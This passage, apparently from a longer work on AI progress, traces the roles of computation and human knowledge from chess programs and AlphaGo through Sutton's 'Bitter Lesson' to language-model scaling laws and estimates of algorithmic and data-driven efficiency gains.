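The hardware forecasts did well, but hardware that matches a brain's estimated power isn't enough without the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest example for emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, so the graphics processor in Sandberg's example could run about 17,000 worms at once. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers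 didn't know enough about how the worm's neurons behave, and this seems to have been a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Software that learns also needs computing power for training. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run software as capable as a person might therefore be far too weak to train it. Moravec had anticipated part of this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot.

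Bostrom hoped to get the software by copying the brain's methods of learning, and made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about them by 2012. He doubted backpropagation, which trains an artificial network by working backwards from its errors to adjust its connections. He considered it biologically unrealistic and thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. The computing power arrived roughly when he expected, and AI developers used it to train networks with many billions of connections by backpropagation.

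## 1997 to 2019: search and learning against built-in human knowledge

Engineers with enough computing power still have to decide how to use it, a choice chess programmers faced early. A chess program can examine as many positions as possible, or use what people know about chess to examine only a few good ones.

### Shannon's two strategies

Claude Shannon described both approaches in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Both use a formula that scores a position by adding up the values of the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and making small corrections, such as subtracting half a point for a weak pawn. The program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that White will choose the highest score and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three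 replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. With about 30 legal moves in a position, three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, a very optimistic speed in 1950, the program would need over 16 minutes a move. It would also play badly, because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and evaluate the position as if it had won a queen. A type B program follows captures and checks until the position settles down, and uses rules of thumb to discard moves that look pointless.

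Shannon preferred type B. He cited the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked a chess master to think aloud and counted only 44 positions in the analysis. Yet Shannon didn't want to design the program "in our own image". He thought a computer should calculate far more than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. He also thought a little selection would help it a great deal.

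Most early programmers followed Shannon. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. The main algorithm was alpha-beta search, which skips positions that can't affect the choice of move. In Shannon's example, once the program has calculated that White's first move guarantees +1, it can drop the second move as soon as it finds Black's reply that scores −7, because White already has something better. At best, the program scores five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

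Alpha-beta search saves more work as the search gets deeper. For three moves by each side, with 30 choices every time, it examines about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million if it tries the best moves first. The success of "brute force" in chess therefore owed a good deal to an algorithm that skips most positions.

### What Belle gained from deeper search

In 1977, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories developed Belle, a computer built only to play chess. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and it cost $17,000.

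Thompson used Belle to measure how much strength a program gains from deeper search. He had it play against itself, with one copy looking one ply further ahead than the other (a ply is one move by one player). The copies were otherwise identical. The one that looked four plies ahead scored 16 points out of 20 against the one that looked three ahead. Chess players convert such scores into differences in Elo rating:

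rating difference = 400 × log10(share of points won / share of points lost).

A score of 16 to 4 gives a rating difference of 400 × log10(4), or 241 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists Belle's average gains in two sets of experiments as 246 points per ply in 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, and 217 points per ply in 300 games at depths of four to nine.

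Each extra ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, or roughly two and a half doublings. Belle therefore gained about 100 points each time its computing power doubled. Mysliwietz later measured 109 points per doubling with a different program. Thompson extrapolated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. On this pattern, steady progress requires exponentially more computation, as in the scaling laws that researchers later fitted to language models.

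Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, so the measurements were rough. The five-ply copy beat the four-ply copy by 14.5 to 5.5, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 430 rating points. Heinz repeated the experiment in 2000 with the commercial program Fritz 6, playing over 17,000 games at depths of up to 12 plies. Extra search still helped at greater depths, but the gain shrank, with the copy that searched further winning less often and drawing more often.

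In a similar experiment by Hans Berliner's team, the chess program Hitech gained 195 points per ply, while Lotech, the same program with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained 232. Lotech would be expected to gain more if deeper search finds some of what built-in knowledge supplies. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

### How Deep Blue beat Kasparov

Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. It was a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chips made for chess. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*. Together, the 480 chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged about 200 million. Some loss is hard to avoid, because in alpha-beta search the moves one processor can skip often depend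 on results from the others.

The general-purpose processors searched the first several plies and sent the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies and scored the outcomes. Each request to a chip was a large operation, in which a processor sent one position and received one score after the chip had examined thousands of positions without outside communication. Deep Blue also followed forcing lines well beyond its normal depth, as Shannon had recommended for type B programs.

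Deep Blue's designers considered the speed of its chips secondary, although people often describe the machine as a victory for brute force. They wanted each chip to hold every scoring rule they could find in chess books, along with rules to correct the known weaknesses of computers. According to the physicist Michael Nielsen, the scoring formula used about 8,000 features of a position. For example, a rook got a bonus for being on a file with no pawns in its way. It got about half that bonus if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, since the pawn might soon leave the file. The team later called this rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters had also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and the programmers could adjust the scoring between games.

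Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996, when it examined about 100 million positions a second. Its result in the 1997 rematch was about 180 Elo points better. By Belle's figures, doubling the speed would explain at most 100 of those points. The new chess knowledge may explain the rest, but two six-game matches are too few to be sure.

Chess software soon improved. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, went through the 1997 Deep Blue games with the program Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match planned for 2001. He was shocked to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue, even though his laptop had no chess chips and searched far fewer positions.

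Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can play chess at the highest level without choosing moves the way a grandmaster does. It is much weaker evidence that processing power can replace human knowledge, because people supplied much of the knowledge in its scoring formula.

### Learned features in speech and vision

In speech and vision, learning from data replaced much of this hand-built knowledge. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a speech recognition competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and what signal it produces, and then search for the most probable sentence. Sutton says the statistical methods won, although the most successful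 program, Harpy, combined hand-built knowledge of pronunciation and grammar with a search for the best-scoring path. Statistical methods did take over the field in the following decades, and neural networks later replaced most of the remaining hand-built parts.

The turning point in vision came in 2012 at the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Most entrants used features that people had designed, such as descriptions of the edges around a point. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton instead trained a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

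The network learned its own features, but only from photographs that people had labelled, and training took five or six days on two graphics cards. The network didn't fit into the memory of one card, so the researchers designed it in two halves, one on each card, that exchanged data only at certain layers.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

Go was harder for computers than chess because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks that learned to score positions and suggest moves. Scientific American reported that the program was trained on millions of moves by human experts and then played many games against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1.

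AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with only the rules and never saw a human game. Its network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The program uses the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually gives a better choice of move than the network alone.
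2. It plays the chosen move and continues like this until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual winner.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

| Version | Training | Hardware for playing | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play, over several months | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
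| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | Beat Ke Jie 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. DeepMind also trained a similar network solely to predict the moves of human professionals. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after about a day, though it was still worse at predicting professionals' moves.

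The 100–0 score exaggerates how much AlphaGo Zero gained from ignoring human games, because its algorithm had also improved. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used nearly the same algorithm and the same number of chips but began with human games and some hand-designed inputs. Zero's 89–11 win over Master therefore suggests that human knowledge had become a handicap, though differences in the amount of training may explain part of the result. Google DeepMind (2017) credited the gains in power and efficiency more to the change of algorithm than to hardware.

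AlphaGo Zero used the four TPUs only for playing. According to *AlphaGo Zero*, an encyclopedia article, 64 graphics processors and 19 ordinary servers trained the network. Generating the games took much more hardware. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At around 200 moves a game, that is over 12 years of computing time, so some 1,500 machines must have been playing at once. AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge by using an enormous amount of computation.

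DeepMind then generalised the method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, again from the rules alone. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 28 and drew 72, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Shannon's type B strategy had finally succeeded, except that the program had learned for itself which moves to ignore.

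All of the search can even happen before play begins. DeepMind researchers later trained a network with 270 million parameters to play online blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. The network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which had done the searching when the researchers prepared the training data.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His March 2019 essay draws a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. He begins by arguing that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over slightly more time than a typical project takes.

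In Sutton's account of AI's history, researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, he argues, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning. He concludes that general methods able to use growing computation are the most effective "by a large margin".

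The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Suppose expert rules help a program as much as a tenfold increase in computation would, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. A general program without the rules will reach the expert program's original level in five years. But the expert program can run on the new machines too, and if its tenfold advantage lasts, the general program will never catch up. The general program will overtake it only if built-in knowledge makes the expert program worse at using additional computation.

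Sutton offers two reasons to expect this. Built-in knowledge makes methods more complicated and so harder to scale, and researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other. Go is the best evidence among his cases. The program trained on human moves started ahead of the one trained without them, but fell behind within a day. Deep Blue fits less well because it used both approaches.

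Sutton objects to programmers building "how we think we think" into their machines. His objection applies to the General Problem Solver, which copied the reasoning steps people reported, but not to emulating the brain. An emulation of neurons wouldn't depend on anyone's theory of how people reason, and it would use a lot of computation. Copying the way brains learn would fit the essay even better, because Sutton wants machines that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". So someone could accept the whole essay and still believe that AI has to imitate the brain's methods of learning. In 1976, Moravec came closer to arguing that processing power matters and emulation doesn't.

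### Objections to the lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied six days later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had just moved their ingenuity elsewhere. His first example was convolution, the design behind most image networks of the time. People know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and they built that knowledge into convolutional networks by making them apply the same small filter everywhere.

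Convolution uses human knowledge to reduce both how much a network has to learn and how much memory bandwidth it needs. For a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a layer that produces one number per pixel has 4.3 billion connection strengths if every output is connected separately to every pixel. With a filter that covers three by three pixels, it has nine. The processor uses each of the nine about 65,000 times per picture, so it fetches much less data from memory.

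Later work partly answered this objection. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained an image network that cut pictures into patches and had to learn most of the relations between them. It did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. This is the pattern Sutton described, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and later stops helping. But the network needed hundreds of times more data to do better, so Brooks was right that the knowledge had been worth a lot.

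Brooks also argued that people build in knowledge when they assemble and label training data, and again when they choose a network's architecture. This is true, but the new kind of effort applies to more problems. A rule about rooks and pawns helps only in chess, while engineers have used convolution for faces, tumours and road signs. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test of whether built-in knowledge excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution mostly passes, but a program restricted to moves that human experts would consider fails because it might never find a better one.

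AlphaZero also relied on human design. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game and a method of searching through future moves that suits games in which two players take turns and can both see the whole board. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero needed less of this design because it learned its own model of how each game works, though people still designed its search. It also learned 57 Atari video games.

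Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing down and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a brain uses 20. So far, the slowdown hasn't had the effect he feared. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, computation has kept getting cheaper, and companies have also spent far more on it. The energy gap is harder to dismiss, especially for small robots.

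Nielsen objects that a method that wins "ultimately" might take five years or a hundred to do so. He guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero in 1997. By common estimates, training AlphaGo Zero used at least 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken the fastest computer of 1997 about 2,000 years. Even a thousandth of that training would have taken two years, so adding human knowledge was the right decision for anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov in the 1990s.

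Nielsen also cites areas where built-in knowledge still works better. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that ordinary neural networks are almost hopeless at some problems in particle physics, but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. His suggestion seems right, and it fits the earlier example of sorting.

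The lack of a simulator is probably the biggest obstacle outside games. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games quickly because the rules of Go define exactly what happens after each move and who has won. A robot that needed a minute for each attempt at a household task would take over nine years to make 4.9 million attempts. Faster processors wouldn't shorten the attempts, although more robots could gather the experience sooner.

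### Sutton on language models

Many AI developers cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to train ever larger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the lesson.

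Sutton's main reason was that a language model learns what a person would say but gets no feedback from the world on whether that was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the reward provides a way to test what a program has learned. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning by trial and error. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training of this kind. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but he considered this closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works. He also said that researchers who start with human knowledge could in principle move on to scalable methods, but in practice have always become stuck.

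The history of Go supports Sutton only in part. AlphaGo Lee started from human games, and a program trained without them overtook it. But DeepMind built both programs within two years, so its researchers weren't stuck for long. They could also discard the human games because Go has an exact score and a perfect simulator. Conversation has neither, and no system trained without human text has come close to language models at the tasks they perform. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel concluded that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

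Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he started it in July with Khurram Javed and called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they believe the world is far more complex than any simulator. They want to build a system with a trillion connections that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, as a brain does.

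These aims put Sutton closer to the view that algorithms are the bottleneck than many readers of his essay would expect. He still wants methods that improve with more computation, but he thinks the field hasn't found them yet. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports from a speech in Shanghai that Sutton can't yet build the design he has in mind and thinks artificial general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

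## 2020 to 2026: scaling laws and the shares of computation, algorithms and data

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" made an argument about the long run and did not estimate how much a given increase in computation should help. Within a year, researchers at OpenAI had measured this for language models. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the results followed simple formulas, now known as scaling laws. AI companies have since used such formulas to plan their largest training runs. The formulas support the view that more processing power reliably makes models better, but they also show how much more computation each improvement takes.

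### Loss and training compute

A language model learns by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always one half, and zero if p were always one.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked with transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and learned from up to 23 billion tokens. If the model was the right size for the budget and had enough text, its loss depended on the training compute C as

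L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. Tenfold compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. That favours computation over clever design, although all of these networks were still transformers.

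They also gave what became the standard estimate of training compute. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Backpropagation, which then adjusts the parameters, takes about twice as much again. Training N parameters on D tokens therefore takes

C ≈ 6ND.

### How to divide a training budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

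Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. They summarised the results in a formula with separate terms for the two:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word after "she ordered a" could be "coffee" or "taxi". The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

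To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It was a quarter of the size and learned from over four times as much text. Applying the published formula to both models shows why they expected Chinchilla to do better.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
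| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. The improvement over Gopher came entirely from dividing the same amount of computation differently.

The formula also gives the return on more computation. When a developer divides each budget in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss (L − E) is proportional to

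C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. The best model for the new budget is 2.8 times as large and is trained on 3.5 times as much text. If the reducible loss starts at 0.25, it falls to about 0.175 with ten times the compute and to 0.12 with a hundred times.

### Corrections to the formulas

Researchers later explained most of the disagreement between the two groups. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), one team attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a large part of a small model. Another team found that the training settings also mattered.

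Hoffmann and colleagues had made a mistake of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used only 20. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

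The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Under this formula, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, slightly more than under the original.

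Errors in dividing a training budget between model size and data waste fairly little of it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias in the most widely used method of choosing a model's size. Applied to Meta's published data for its Llama 3 models, the method overestimated the best amount of text for the largest one by about 60%. The mistake would waste only 6.5% of the training budget, because near the best division, extra data makes up for most of the performance lost by using a smaller model.

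*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect millions of people to use a model usually train a smaller one on far more text. This makes training less efficient, but a model with half the parameters costs about half as much to run.

### Why a lower loss is not a capability

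The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one multiplication, and the answer is a single token. A model that goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99% has learned to do the multiplication, but its average loss over the text falls by only 0.005. Another model could lower its loss by more than that by getting better at predicting commas, and it would then rank as the better model under the scaling formula.

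Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so comparing models' losses on different texts can be misleading. Even on the same text, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better test score. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the recipes behind two older systems, GPT-2 and NeoX. At their largest budget, the NeoX recipe had a lower loss on held-out text than the GPT-2 recipe but did worse on a set of multiple-choice tests. They suspected noise in the tests, which is plausible for models this small.

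A model at the irreducible loss would predict text as well as anything could, including the mistakes people make in it. Whether it would also give correct answers depends on its later training and what its users ask it to do. So the scaling laws are good evidence that computation improves prediction, but researchers need separate evidence for how much it improves abilities.

### Telling computation apart from better methods

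New models usually use both more computation and better methods. To separate the two, researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from how much computation the better methods save.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes two ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from published models. One is to choose a level of performance and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Few models qualify at any one level, so the results are noisy, and one such estimate gave an absurd rate of 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. An influential 2024 estimate of this kind wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Across the published estimates, the error bars run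 from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the shortage of comparable test results. Each benchmark becomes too easy within a few years, so early and late models have often never taken the same test. The researchers therefore linked the tests through models that had taken several of them. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b depends on its capability C_m, the benchmark's difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

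score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Next they assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute F:

C_m = k ln(F) + b.

Here b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four, the Llama 3.1 family gives twenty, and the full range is 1 to 50.

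Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

### Old and new networks side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did test it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by training old and new kinds of network. The 2024 estimate had put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, and they wanted to find out where that gain came from.

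They began with ablations of activation functions, normalisation, the way the network encodes the position of each word, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. In an ablation, a researcher swaps one component of a modern system for an older version and measures how much more compute the system then needs to reach the same loss. Most of these components saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from the change of network described below, multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern system was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenisers and a design called mixture of experts brought the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

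To test whether the savings grow with scale, the researchers compared a modern transformer, a transformer with components from around 2017, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. They trained each kind at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rates separately. The final set of experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

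| Network | Reducible loss is proportional to | Reduction from tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | C^−0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with older components | C^−0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | C^−0.093 | 19% |

(All of these exponents are smaller than the 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and a different tokeniser.)

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the small refinements since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so its disadvantage grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. Given these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

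The other change that depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan's division of the budget to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this switch from the published formula instead of testing it. They then extrapolated all their estimates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
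| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300-fold (10^3.12). The total gain is 10^3.53, so these two changes account for 3.12/3.53, or 88%, of it on a logarithmic scale.

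This is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Epoch AI objects that the LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two changes kept the largest share. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The finding that one change dominates is therefore more reliable than the figure of 88%.

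### What this means for the claim about computation

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what researchers had counted as algorithmic progress came from using one invention at increasing scales. For someone with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods gave about a 20-fold gain, while Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, gave a 32-fold gain over the same length of time. Methods contributed more than hardware only for developers who also kept increasing their budgets. This supports the weak reading of the claim, that computation is usually the bottleneck.

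Computation alone does not explain the gains in AI capability. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces an LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and a transformer's by 19%, so the invention of the transformer made later increases in compute more effective.

The strong reading, that any reasonable program will do with enough computation, is more plausible on these figures than one might expect. On the central estimate, the methods of 2012 would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10^22. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 to train the largest Llama 3 model, so roughly that much computation is available. But an LSTM has to read its text in order, which makes it hard to spread the work over many thousands of processors, and nobody knows whether its loss would keep falling at the same rate up to that scale.

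Genewein and colleagues dispute that a few inventions dominate, and attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Both descriptions are correct, but only the first includes the transformer's own growing advantage over LSTMs.

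### How much of the gain comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with different training texts, which may account for much of the remaining gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) described 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text, often written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

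For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one published collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the newer text came from the same crawl of the web as the older collections, so most of the improvement in the text came from choosing which pages to keep.

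Together, the 2025 recipe and text saved about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text probably helps small models most, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well. They think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

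Better data can also hide earlier computation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but only after someone had trained BERT. The same is true when a developer uses one model to write or filter another's training text.

The finite supply of human text limits data selection. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

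The estimates differ widely in the shares they give to computation and to everything else. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, cheaper chips and higher spending together increase computation 3.75-fold a year. Combining this rate with each estimate of efficiency gives the share, again measured in logarithms, of growth in effective compute that comes from better methods and data.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Share of growth |
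|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, small models | 1.57-fold | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 36% |
| Genewein and colleagues | Conservative overall figure | 3-fold | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 58% |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 64% |

Epoch AI's 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold, so the order of the lower rows means little. The figures differ partly because the two lowest leave out post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished text predictor to follow instructions and solve problems. The highest figure includes post-training, which has produced a lot of recent progress.

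### Computation at the time of use

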